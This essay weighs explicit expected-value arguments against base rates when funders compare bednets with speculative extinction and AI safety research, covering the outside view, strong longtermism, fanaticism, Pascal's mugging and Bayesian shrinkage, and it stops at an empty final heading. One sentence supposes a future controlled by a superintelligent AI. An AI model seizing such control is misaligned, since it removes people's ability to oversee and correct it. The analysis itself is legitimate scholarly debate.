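# Explicit arguments and base rates in judging high-impact speculative interventions

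## Explicit arguments, base rates and speculative interventions

People who fund work for the public good often have to judge projects whose benefits nobody has measured. Research to prevent human extinction is the usual example. The case for it is an explicit argument, meaning a stated chain of premises or estimates leading to a conclusion about a project's impact. The conclusion is often that the benefit is enormous, but the record of similar claims and projects can suggest a much smaller one. Philosophers, forecasters and grantmakers have argued for more than a decade about how much to trust the argument and how much to trust the record.

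Suppose a donor with $1 million can either buy insecticide-treated bednets for families in malarial regions or fund research meant to lower the chance of human extinction.

Researchers have tested bednets in randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the nets. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, estimates that the nets reduce child mortality by 17%. In May 2026, GiveWell, an organization that looks for cost-effective charities, approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that this will avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each, so the donor's $1 million would avert about 240. In GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, staff report that they compared their predictions for earlier Congolese net campaigns with a national survey and found that infections had fallen by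 close to the predicted amount.

The research has no comparable evidence behind it. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the best-known philosophical defence of such spending, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, one of their main examples. They rely instead on expert opinion and their own cautious guesses. Their figures imply that $1 million of the research is worth about a million lives, using the smallest of their three estimates of how many people are still to come. The research is a speculative intervention, because nobody has measured its effect and its supporters infer it mainly by reasoning, often about events without precedent.

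At least one funder faces this choice. Coefficient Giving (2026) supplied $212 million of the bednet money and has also invited proposals for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Those grants are typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

The 240 deaths and the million lives are both expected values. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one in a thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, the same as a project certain to save 1,000, although the first project will almost certainly save nobody.

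The two figures differ greatly in how rough they are. GiveWell puts the middle half of its range for the Congo grant between 5.4 and 20.8 times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness, so the top of that range is about four times the bottom. Greaves and MacAskill get answers for AI safety spending that differ by a factor of ten billion, depending on which of their estimates of the future population one uses. (These are not ranges of quite the same kind, but the contrast is hardly subtle.)

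A donor who hears the figure of a million lives will already have some view of what research grants tend to achieve. That view, expressed as a probability distribution, is the donor's prior. The right prior is not obvious. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) gives the example of a charity that treats children for intestinal worms. The prior could be based on the good done per dollar by the average deworming charity, the average health charity, the average charity of any sort, or the average altruistic expenditure. GiveWell had none of these figures.

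Each of those groups is a reference class, a set of past cases judged similar to the case at hand. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred within the class. A forecaster who starts from the base rate takes the outside view. For the extinction research, this might mean asking what share of past research programmes aimed at averting a disaster changed what governments or companies did. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the project: who the researchers are, what they will study, and how their findings would make a catastrophe less likely. Both terms come from forecasting, but people also use them in other ways, as EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes.

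An explicit argument can combine the inside view with base rates. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, start their estimate of how long humanity might last with the lifespan of the average mammalian species, which suggests at least a million years. They then argue that humans are unusual because of their technology and geographical spread, and bring in much longer benchmarks. Such an argument can contain several base rates and still reach a conclusion far out of line with the track record of similar arguments.

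### The textbook committee

The distinction between the two views goes back to Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and they illustrated this with an embarrassing story about one of themselves.

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgement and decision making. He recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of meetings the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons, and everybody felt that things were going well. Kahneman asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to submit a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

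He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing and say how they had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said, with some discomfort, that about 40% had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Asked whether the present team was better placed, he said it was, if anything, slightly below average. Kahneman and Lovallo write that nobody in the room, including the experts in forecasting, questioned the relevance of these numbers. But the team did not act on them. It finished the book about eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no one ever used it.

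Fox's own written estimate had agreed with everyone else's. Until Kahneman asked, he had not connected what he knew about other teams with his guess about this one. The members had extrapolated from the chapters they had already written and had not allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic disputes that lay ahead. No one could have foreseen any particular one of these, but some such trouble is very likely in a long project, and a base rate reflects it without anyone having to list the possibilities.

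Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast in this instance a fluke, which should not count as evidence for the outside view. Fox was working from memory and from the teams he happened to know. The general argument for the outside view is only that a forecaster can use a well-chosen reference class to find roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes to see that an inside-view forecast is far off.

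The committee's case was also easy in two respects. First, its reference class was fairly obvious. The right class is much less obvious for the success of a film or the sales of a book, and in a 2023 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman advised trying more than one class and thinking harder if the results differ. Second, and more important for philanthropy, the members were forecasting when they would finish, not how much good the book would do. If someone in 1976 had estimated how many pupils would benefit, Fox's figure of seven to ten years would not have corrected the estimate. The team would have needed a record of finished curricula and whether schools adopted them. A donor weighing extinction research likewise needs a record of effects, which is much harder to find than a record of completion times.

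### Validity, accuracy and policy

People who dispute a large estimate often object to different things. One person doubts that the conclusion follows from the premises. Another accepts that it follows but doubts the numbers. A third may object to neither and still think that people who act on arguments of this kind will do badly in the long run.

Validity can fail even when every input is right. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software worked in imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the case in a broader argument about risk estimates. An estimate, they point out, rests on a theory, a model and a set of calculations, any of which may be faulty. So when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the figure holds only on condition that the report's argument is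 sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times the report's figure. Doubt about the argument raises the estimate here because the estimate was so low. Ord and colleagues note that doubt would lower a very high estimate.

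The same reasoning applies to the donor's research grant, but it does not settle whether to make the grant. If the argument for the grant has only one chance in ten of being sound, and the grant does no good otherwise, a million expected lives become 100,000, which is still far more than 240.

Accuracy is a separate matter. Greaves and MacAskill cite expert judgements that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial superintelligence at 1–10%, and to be cautious they use 0.1%. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. Surveys stand behind the first number. Behind the second there is only the judgement of two philosophers, and a good deal hangs on it. If the true share were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the logic would be just as good as before, but the donor's $1 million would be worth about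 100 lives on the smallest population estimate, and the bednets would win. (On their main estimate the research would still be ahead by a vast margin.)

The question about policy concerns a whole practice of giving. GiveWell asked in 2011 what the world would be like if donors simply backed whatever had the highest estimated value. Charities would have every reason to announce ambitious programmes and disclose nothing that might lower the estimate. Donors would also have little reason to pay for sceptical inquiry into a project whose estimated value was far above the alternatives, which is when it is most useful. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky defends his method as a route to "better decisions", which he distinguishes from "correct beliefs". He is willing to tell people that he sees no problem with their reasoning but will still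 give it little weight. This position is coherent, though it sounds evasive, if arguments in which nobody can find a flaw often turn out wrong. Policy considerations can also favour the long shot. A funder who makes a hundred such grants may do very well if one succeeds, and would miss that success by refusing them all.

### Why speculative impact is hard to check

People can soon check ordinary forecasts against outcomes. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) assign probabilities to predictions, such as that a grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. A year later, someone checks whether the grantee reached it. After enough of these checks, the foundation can tell whether the things its staff called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

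It may take decades to find out whether a judgement about a speculative project was right. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended only in 2022. Few people keep such careful records, and when Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts of ten years or more, he found it hard to learn much of value, partly because forecasters had so often worded their predictions too vaguely to be scored.

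Waiting longer for results would not help much when the event is rare. In Greaves and MacAskill's cautious numbers, an extra $1 billion raises humanity's chance of getting through the century without an AI catastrophe from 99.9% to 99.901%. A safe century is almost equally likely whether or not the money helps, so a donor would learn almost nothing about the grant from seeing one. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be no one left to evaluate the grant.

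Some parts of the chain from an intervention to a lower risk of extinction are easier to observe. For example, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. How much this lowered the risk of extinction still has to be inferred, but the inference is better grounded than any available for AI safety research.

Judging a grant also requires estimating the counterfactual, what would have happened without it, which nobody ever observes. A trial of bednets gets close, because the villages without nets show roughly how the others would have fared, but extinction research has no control group. Even with nets, a donor has to guess what other funders would have done. The Congo grant is to buy 92 million nets, and GiveWell estimates that only about 46 million of the nets distributed will be additional. It also estimates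 that 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no campaign without the money, while Coefficient Giving, announcing the same grant, gave the number as 10. Estimates for bednets and extinction research both depend on a model, so the difference is one of degree. Most of the bednet model rests on measurements, and its guesses change the answer by a factor of two or so rather than by many powers of ten.

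### Four positions

There are four main views on what the donor should do with the estimate of a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill would largely follow it, because they estimate that even on cautious assumptions the best work on the far future has a much higher expected benefit than bednets. GiveWell argued in 2011 that a donor should treat such an estimate as a noisy measurement and adjust it toward a prior, adjusting rougher estimates more. In the 2014 essay, Karnofsky recommended looking at the decision from several perspectives and capping the influence of the uncertain ones, however large their numbers. Finally, sceptics think that neither explicit arguments nor base rates yield usable probabilities for such events, a view that Narayanan and Kapoor defend in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

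## The case for following explicit expected-value arguments

On the estimate of a million lives, the research beats the bednets by a factor of about 4,000. Defenders of explicit expected-value reasoning think that gaps of this size are common in philanthropy and that donors who do not calculate will miss them.

Jonah Sinick, who worked as a research analyst at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that charitable projects plausibly differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition often fails to register such differences. A donor may see two projects as very important even though one does 1,000 times as much good as the other. A calculation that gets the better project's value wrong by a factor of ten will still identify it as better. Sinick concluded that any workable way of choosing had to involve explicit computation. He later abandoned this view because he came to think that such estimates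 were much less robust than he had supposed.

The argument depends on true values varying widely and on estimates getting the power of ten roughly right, because errors can spread estimates out as widely as real differences do. If most of the variation among a donor's estimates is error, the projects ranked highest will mostly be the ones whose value was most overestimated.

### Choosing without numbers

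Defenders reply that a donor who refuses to estimate still has to spend the money on something. Suppose 100 trillion people are yet to be born (the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates) and the donor cares about them as much as about people alive now. Then $1 million of research would match the 240 deaths averted by the nets if it lowered the chance of extinction by only about one in 400 billion. A donor who buys the nets because the research is "too uncertain to estimate" is acting as if the research would reduce the risk by less than that.

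A stated probability is at least open to criticism. Someone might put the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic this century at 1% and, on another day, put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 1% as well. Together, these estimates imply that nuclear war and all other causes add nothing to the risk. The same person would probably hold equally inconsistent views without the numbers, but the inconsistency would be harder to notice.

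Greaves and MacAskill use explicit numbers to work out what their opponents must believe. They find that AI safety work does less good per dollar than bednets if there are only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of such catastrophes. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 for bednets. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they admit that this is contentious. Because the numbers are explicit, a critic who disagrees can see which of the three to dispute.

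No probability can reflect a consideration that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. These people would probably have overlooked the value of bringing the scientific revolution forward, and might have backed the spread of Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a reasoner can set aside some probability for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and that their own figures are reasonable even allowing for this. That may be enough to defend the donor's rationality, but it gives less assurance that the money will help, since a medieval donor could have given the same reply.

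### The size of the future

The largest numbers in this debate come from counting future people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that an advanced civilization could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He estimates that it contains about 10¹³ stars and supposes that each could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, for a total of 10²³ people. His main ethical premise is that a worthwhile life counts in full, regardless of how many others there are or how far off it is. On these premises, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

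This looks like an argument for hurrying technology along, but Bostrom thinks it supports caution. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could realistically bring settlement forward by years or decades. Never settling at all would therefore be far worse than settling late. Bostrom calculates that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that a standard utilitarian should put reducing that risk above everything else. (People who speak of "astronomical waste" now usually mean the loss from failing to expand, according to the EA Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*.)

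The strength of this argument depends heavily on its ethical premise. A "person-affecting" view gives no weight to the loss of people who would never exist. Under that view, the harm Bostrom counts is that extinction would take, by his estimate, about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. That would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty and disease, so reducing the risk would be one very important cause among several, unless people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the settled universe.

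Greaves and MacAskill defend a broader conclusion, which they call strong longtermism. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The expected number of future people is vast.
2. Society can do things now whose effects on the far future are predictable enough, and last long enough, to matter.
3. An option is as good as its expected effect on total welfare, whenever that welfare occurs.
4. On this measure, the best options for the far future do far more good per dollar than the best ways of helping people now.
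5. So in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future, and most of their expected benefit lies there.

The first premise is easier to defend than it looks, because the expected number of future people depends heavily on the largest possibilities. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the Milky Way adds at least 10³². Greaves and MacAskill take 10²⁴ as their main estimate and 10¹⁸ as a low one. For readers who distrust scenarios involving space settlement and digital minds, they add a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, equivalent to ten billion people a century on Earth for a million years.

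Greaves and MacAskill defend the second premise against the objection that the effects of anything done today will fade. They answer that some states of the world persist once entered. Extinction is the clearest case. Another is a future controlled by a superintelligent AI, or by a dictator who has used one to make his rule permanent. Such a future might have a huge population, so preventing it would matter even to many people who see no loss in extinction itself.

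For the fourth premise, they estimate how many lives, or benefits of equal value, $100 would buy. Their pandemic estimate, for instance, assumes that the chance of extinction from a pandemic this century is 1 in 22,000 and that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that chance by a hundredth.

| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴ people) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
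|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, pandemic spending falls slightly short of bednets and asteroid detection falls far short. Only AI safety still beats bednets, so donors who refuse to count on space settlement or digital minds have to rely on the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

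Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if nothing on the list were worth funding, society could pay for research into what would be, or invest the money until a good opportunity appeared. An opponent must then hold that no such opportunity exists and that nobody is likely to find one. This makes the general thesis harder to refute, though it does not show that any particular research grant is worth the money.

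Others would reject longtermism on moral grounds. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, suspects that doing so creates worse problems than accepting it, and thinks opponents would do better to appeal to descriptive facts. If he is right, the dispute depends on whether anyone can predictably change the far future, and by how much.

### The demand for proof

Many people want strong empirical evidence that a programme works before they fund it, and therefore favour scaling up proven programmes. *Two observations about 'skeptical vs speculative' effective altruism*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible), argues that by their own standard these sceptics should not be confident that strong evidence is necessary. Nobody has proved that the best proven programme does more expected good than a speculative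 one that looks important and neglected. Finding out would take a large project, over many years, on matters such as the average long-run return to basic science. The post compares the sceptics to the logical positivists, philosophers whose test for meaningful statements seemed to rule out the test itself, but grants that the point is not decisive.

In the comments, a self-described sceptic replied that hardly anyone holds such a strict view. Proof comes in degrees, the commenter argued, and people can fund speculative work sometimes, but less often than its enthusiasts would like. The commenter compared two charities. The first would do 101 times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation if a fair hundred-sided die came up 100. The second has no track record or expert backing, only a rough calculation suggesting a 1% chance of doing 101 times as much good. On paper, both have the same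 expected value, but the commenter would choose only the first over the malaria charity. The commenter added that nobody has proved which way of weighing evidence is best, so everyone has to rely on a best guess, which may be to discount speculative projects.

This seems a good answer. The charge of inconsistency works only against someone who refuses to believe anything unproven, not someone who discounts it. But the sceptic still has to explain how large the discount should be, and the commenters could not settle that from history. One credited the demand for evidence with saving thousands of lives through bednets, and blamed its absence for PlayPumps, roundabouts that were supposed to pump water while children played on them. Another pointed out that the pumps cost four times as much as ordinary ones and that the recipients did not want them, which was reason enough for caution without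 any trial. The same commenter argued that medical research has done far more good than scaling up proven programmes, although no one can show in advance that a line of research will succeed.

The post also quotes Alyssa Vance, who thinks donors are too cautious because they gain nothing personally from a spectacular success. She compares giving to investing, where risky assets pay more over time. But those assets pay more because other investors demand a premium for holding them, and no market ensures that risky charities do more good than safe ones. It is more useful to ask, as the post does, whether the rest of society has left more good opportunities untouched among safe projects or risky ones.

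### Appeals to the outside view

A sceptic may point to a base rate instead of asking for proof. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complains that people often do this to end a discussion without answering the argument. He accepts that base rates should sometimes settle the question. In one experiment, Japanese students said they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past. They expected to finish their new essays ten days early, but again finished one day early. Yudkowsky agrees that in such a case it makes sense to ask about last time and ignore the student's reasons for expecting to do better, because each new essay is much like many the student has already written.

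Yudkowsky denies that self-improving AI belongs to any class of past cases similar enough to base a prediction on. One contributor to the forum LessWrong had dismissed the idea of an AI-driven "Singularity" by grouping it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of them supposedly false. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with earlier jumps in the rate of growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have compared it with the origin of life and the start of human design, which would suggest a still more drastic change. He calls this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis". He argues that the studies of students do not show that any of these comparisons is reliable enough to justify ignoring arguments about how the AI would work.

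Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent more time than almost anyone on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to stop the conversation. He thought that inside and outside views differ in degree, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Another commenter added that a person can reasonably expect a certain kind of argument to be weak and still be willing to hear it.

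Yudkowsky is right that naming a reference class does not refute an argument, particularly when the class has only a few members and someone picked it to suit the conclusion. But his complaint does not make the argument stronger. He says that in unprecedented cases he prefers causal reasoning that yields "weak, vague" predictions, and an expected-value estimate needs much more precise ones. A vague prediction that AI will one day improve itself rapidly gives a donor no way to tell whether $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred or one in a million.

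### Fanaticism

Some of the most serious problems with expected-value reasoning were raised by people who find it attractive. If value can grow without limit, a large enough prize will outweigh any certain benefit, however small the chance of winning it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes a calculation in which Bostrom allows only a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs actually give a figure ten billion times larger, which doesn't change the conclusion.) In a related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, a stranger gets someone's money simply by promising a big enough reward.

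Rejecting fanaticism is hard. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

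To avoid this result, one must either refuse a trade at some point, however much it adds to the prize, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the second option to others and examine ways to justify a refusal.

If value has a ceiling, so that after enough happy years or good lives further ones add almost nothing, the importance of helping people here could depend on how well things went long ago in distant galaxies. If those places already held enough good lives, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value. A ceiling also leads to bizarre caution. Suppose a coin toss gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling, it would be wrong to accept one extra second of misery on tails in return for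 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads instead of ten billion.

A donor could also ignore very small probabilities, but almost every outcome is very improbable when described in enough detail, and the donor cannot ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which disregards the extreme ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties. This version still gives strange results near the cut-off. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives fell just below the cut-off, it would be no better than a chance just above the cut-off of creating one life, even if the two chances differed by a trillionth of a percent.

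A cut-off causes a further problem for the donor with $1 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of AI safety work has one chance in 100,000 of averting a catastrophe, and the donor's share has one chance in 100 million. If the cut-off falls between these probabilities, society should fund the work, but each of a thousand such donors should decline to contribute. Greaves and MacAskill recognize that the worry about fanaticism is more serious for individuals than for society. They note that people sensibly wear helmets and seat belts against risks of one in a million, so society would hardly be fanatical to act on one in 100,000. Kosonen also argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that longtermism can survive the discounting of small probabilities.

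Lastly, one can accept all the devil's trades. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively favor this, because they distrust intuitions about very low probabilities. But Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some very plausible principles, anyone who does so must prefer some gambles to every outcome those gambles could produce. They would give up whatever such a gamble yielded in order to play it again. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. A civilization that reasoned this way might forgo utopia and devote nearly all its resources to searching for infinite value, long after it had become almost certain that there was none to find.

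Tarsney proposes replacing expected value with a weaker rule, stochastic dominance. It rules out an option only if some alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. The rule can leave a donor free to decline a long shot, but for the same reason it may not determine which of two grants to make.

Many effective altruists neither accept fanaticism nor adopt a theory that avoids it. They follow expected-value reasoning some distance and stop when its conclusions become too strange, for example when it implies that they should devote everything to influencing infinitely many beings in unreachable parts of the universe. Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of AI progress, called this line of reasoning "the train to Crazy Town". Those who get off treat a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical as a sign that the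 reasoning contains a mistake, even if they cannot find it.

It is reasonable to doubt a speculative expected-value argument, because a long chain of uncertain premises can contain many errors, and people have usually spent little time looking for errors in a strange argument. But ordinary doubt is not enough to justify rejecting the conclusion, because a large enough benefit will outweigh even a 99% chance that the argument is mistaken. To reject it, one has to give some arguments no weight at all, or reduce their weight as fast as the claimed benefit grows. Anyone who does this needs a reason, from outside the calculation, for trusting expected values in some cases and ignoring them in others. Without one, an effective altruist who funds AI safety but not the search for infinite value has little basis for objecting to a donor who prefers to stop at bednets.

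## The case for pulling rough estimates toward a prior

In a 2011 GiveWell post, Karnofsky offers a reason to trust some expected values more than others. He imagines that he could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If he takes the guess at face value, he should let the child drown and send the money to the researchers. Karnofsky argues that the guess is a noisy measurement, and that he must combine it with what he already knew about how much good $1,000 tends to do to get an expected value.

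Karnofsky's plainest example is a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three online reviews averaging five stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one is the better bet, because three glowing reviews could easily be luck. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, handled such cases by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 when he wrote, and averaging them with the real ones. By that rule the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

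The choice of ten imaginary reviews does not follow from the mathematics. Karnofsky believed the site once used more, and that when it cut the number, lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones at the top of the list.

### The normal model

A charity's estimated impact does not come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the estimate's likely error to judge how far to trust it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

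Suppose the donor's prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the estimate E has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives an adjusted value of

(m/σ² + E/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²).

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with standard deviation s becomes 10/(1 + s²).

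| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |

The estimate is 10 in every row, so a donor who looked only at estimates would be indifferent among the four projects. A donor who followed Karnofsky's approach would much prefer the one with the smallest error.

That donor also has a reason to pay for investigation. A study that cut the error from 10 to 3 and left the estimate at 10 would raise the adjusted value tenfold. Combining independent estimates also reduces the error. A hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, have a combined error of 1 and an adjusted value of 5. But if all hundred share a mistaken assumption, combining them does not reduce the error it causes.

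Karnofsky contrasts this adjustment with the more usual practice of multiplying an estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe, which he says ignores how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. In the comments, he made the same objection to Ord and colleagues' allowance for flawed arguments. Giving the argument for extinction research a one-in-ten chance of being sound weakens the case for it by only a factor of ten, but on Karnofsky's model the right factor could be a hundred or a million.

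### Pascal's mugging

The difference matters most in Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in exchange for a wallet. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) gives a version with numbers. Pascal values his wallet as much as one day of happy life. The mugger offers him 10¹⁸ happy days for it, and Pascal gives him a one in 10¹⁶ chance of telling the truth. The expected reward is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

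A fixed discount does not help, because the mugger only has to promise more. Karnofsky's model gives a different result. He keeps the prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and supposes that the mugger claims a value of X but that the claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. The error then has a standard deviation of X. The claim has a weight of 1/X², against 1 for the prior, and the adjusted value is

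(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

The adjusted estimate is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Past a certain point, the adjusted estimate falls as the mugger promises more.

This happens only because the error grows along with the claim. If the error stayed at 10 whatever the mugger promised, the adjusted value would be X/101, and doubling the promise would double the adjusted value. In this model, larger claims count for less only when the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. An error as large as the claim seems fair, even generous to the mugger, since he can name any number he likes.

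Assuming that the true value is "somewhere between 0 and 2X" is much odder for a research grant. If Greaves and MacAskill are wrong about the share of the risk that money might remove, they may be wrong by a factor of 100 or 10,000.

### Errors that multiply

When errors are multiplicative, it is more natural to apply the formula to logarithms. Karnofsky says his analysis extends to this case but does not work it through, and his result about the mugging does not fully hold when logarithms are used.

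Suppose the prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so that about two thirds of projects lie between 0.1 and 10. Someone estimates a project's value at 1,000, with an error of two orders of magnitude. On the logarithmic scale, the prior's median is 0 and the estimate is 3. Giving the prior a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/4 produces an adjusted figure of 3/5, which is a median of about 4 on the original scale.

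So the estimate falls from 1,000 to 4. An estimate of 1,000,000 with the same error falls to about 16, so the larger claim still counts for more, but its advantage shrinks from a thousandfold to fourfold. It would count for less only if it also had a larger error. With an error of four orders of magnitude, the estimate of 1,000,000 would fall to about 2.

For the donor with $1 million, research looked about 4,000 times as good as bednets on the smallest population estimate. With the spreads above and a prior in which the median research grant is as good as bednets, pulling the estimate toward the prior reduces that to about five times as good. If the prior median is a tenth of the value of bednets, research comes out slightly worse than bednets.

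Those figures are medians, but a donor who wants to maximize expected value needs the mean. This distribution has a long upper tail, and its mean is about eight times its median. Judged by the mean, the research is ahead again by roughly seven to one. It falls behind only if the donor thought beforehand that the median grant did less than about a hundredth as much good as bednets, and many people might think that about research grants. The formula doesn't settle the dispute, but it shifts it from AI catastrophes to ordinary grants, which may be an improvement.

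Russell gets stranger results when he considers mistakes about the probability itself. Suppose half of all muggers have one chance in 10¹⁶ of being honest and half have one in 10²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Each mugger asks Pascal what he thinks the odds are, then promises just enough to make the deal look worth 1.5 wallets. When Pascal guesses the higher probability, the deal is actually worth about 0.75 of a wallet, so he should plan to refuse. When he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the deal is worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore give his wallet only to the muggers who seem less honest.

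Russell also tries a model in which errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. Wider errors require a larger discount, but the discount is always finite, so a big enough offer still outweighs it. Allowing for error can protect a donor from many bad long shots, but it doesn't remove the problem of fanaticism.

### Heavier tails

In a comment replying to Karnofsky, Toby Ord agreed that one should adjust estimates toward a prior but denied that the prior is normal or lognormal in cases like Pascal's mugging. He thought even the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries did not fit a lognormal curve. Some programmes do harm, and a few save so much money that their net cost is almost zero, so the good they do per dollar has no upper limit. Karnofsky answered that normal and lognormal curves were better approximations than Ord allowed, and that most of his own argument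 did not depend on them.

The shape of the prior can matter a great deal. In the normal model, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 came down to 5, which is odd because 5 is five standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate, and so very unlikely under either. The estimate falls that far because a normal prior gives a true value above 10 a probability of less than one in 10²³. A Cauchy prior also peaks at 0 but gives values above 10 a probability of about 3%. With that prior, the same estimate and error come down only to about 9.8.

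If a few projects really are vastly better than the rest, as Sinick argued, an extreme estimate with a modest error may be nearly right, and shrinking it heavily would mean missing the best opportunities. The size of the error matters, though. Suppose that projects ten times as good are always ten times as rare, and that errors are multiplicative. Shrinkage then divides every large estimate by the same amount, so a claim 1,000 times bigger than another stays 1,000 times bigger. The divisor is about 4 if the error is half an order of magnitude, about 200 if it is one order, and over a billion if it is two (or as far as the prior's lower limit allows). Heavy tails therefore help a project with a well-measured large effect much more than one whose supporters could be wrong by a factor of 100.

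### The optimizer's curse

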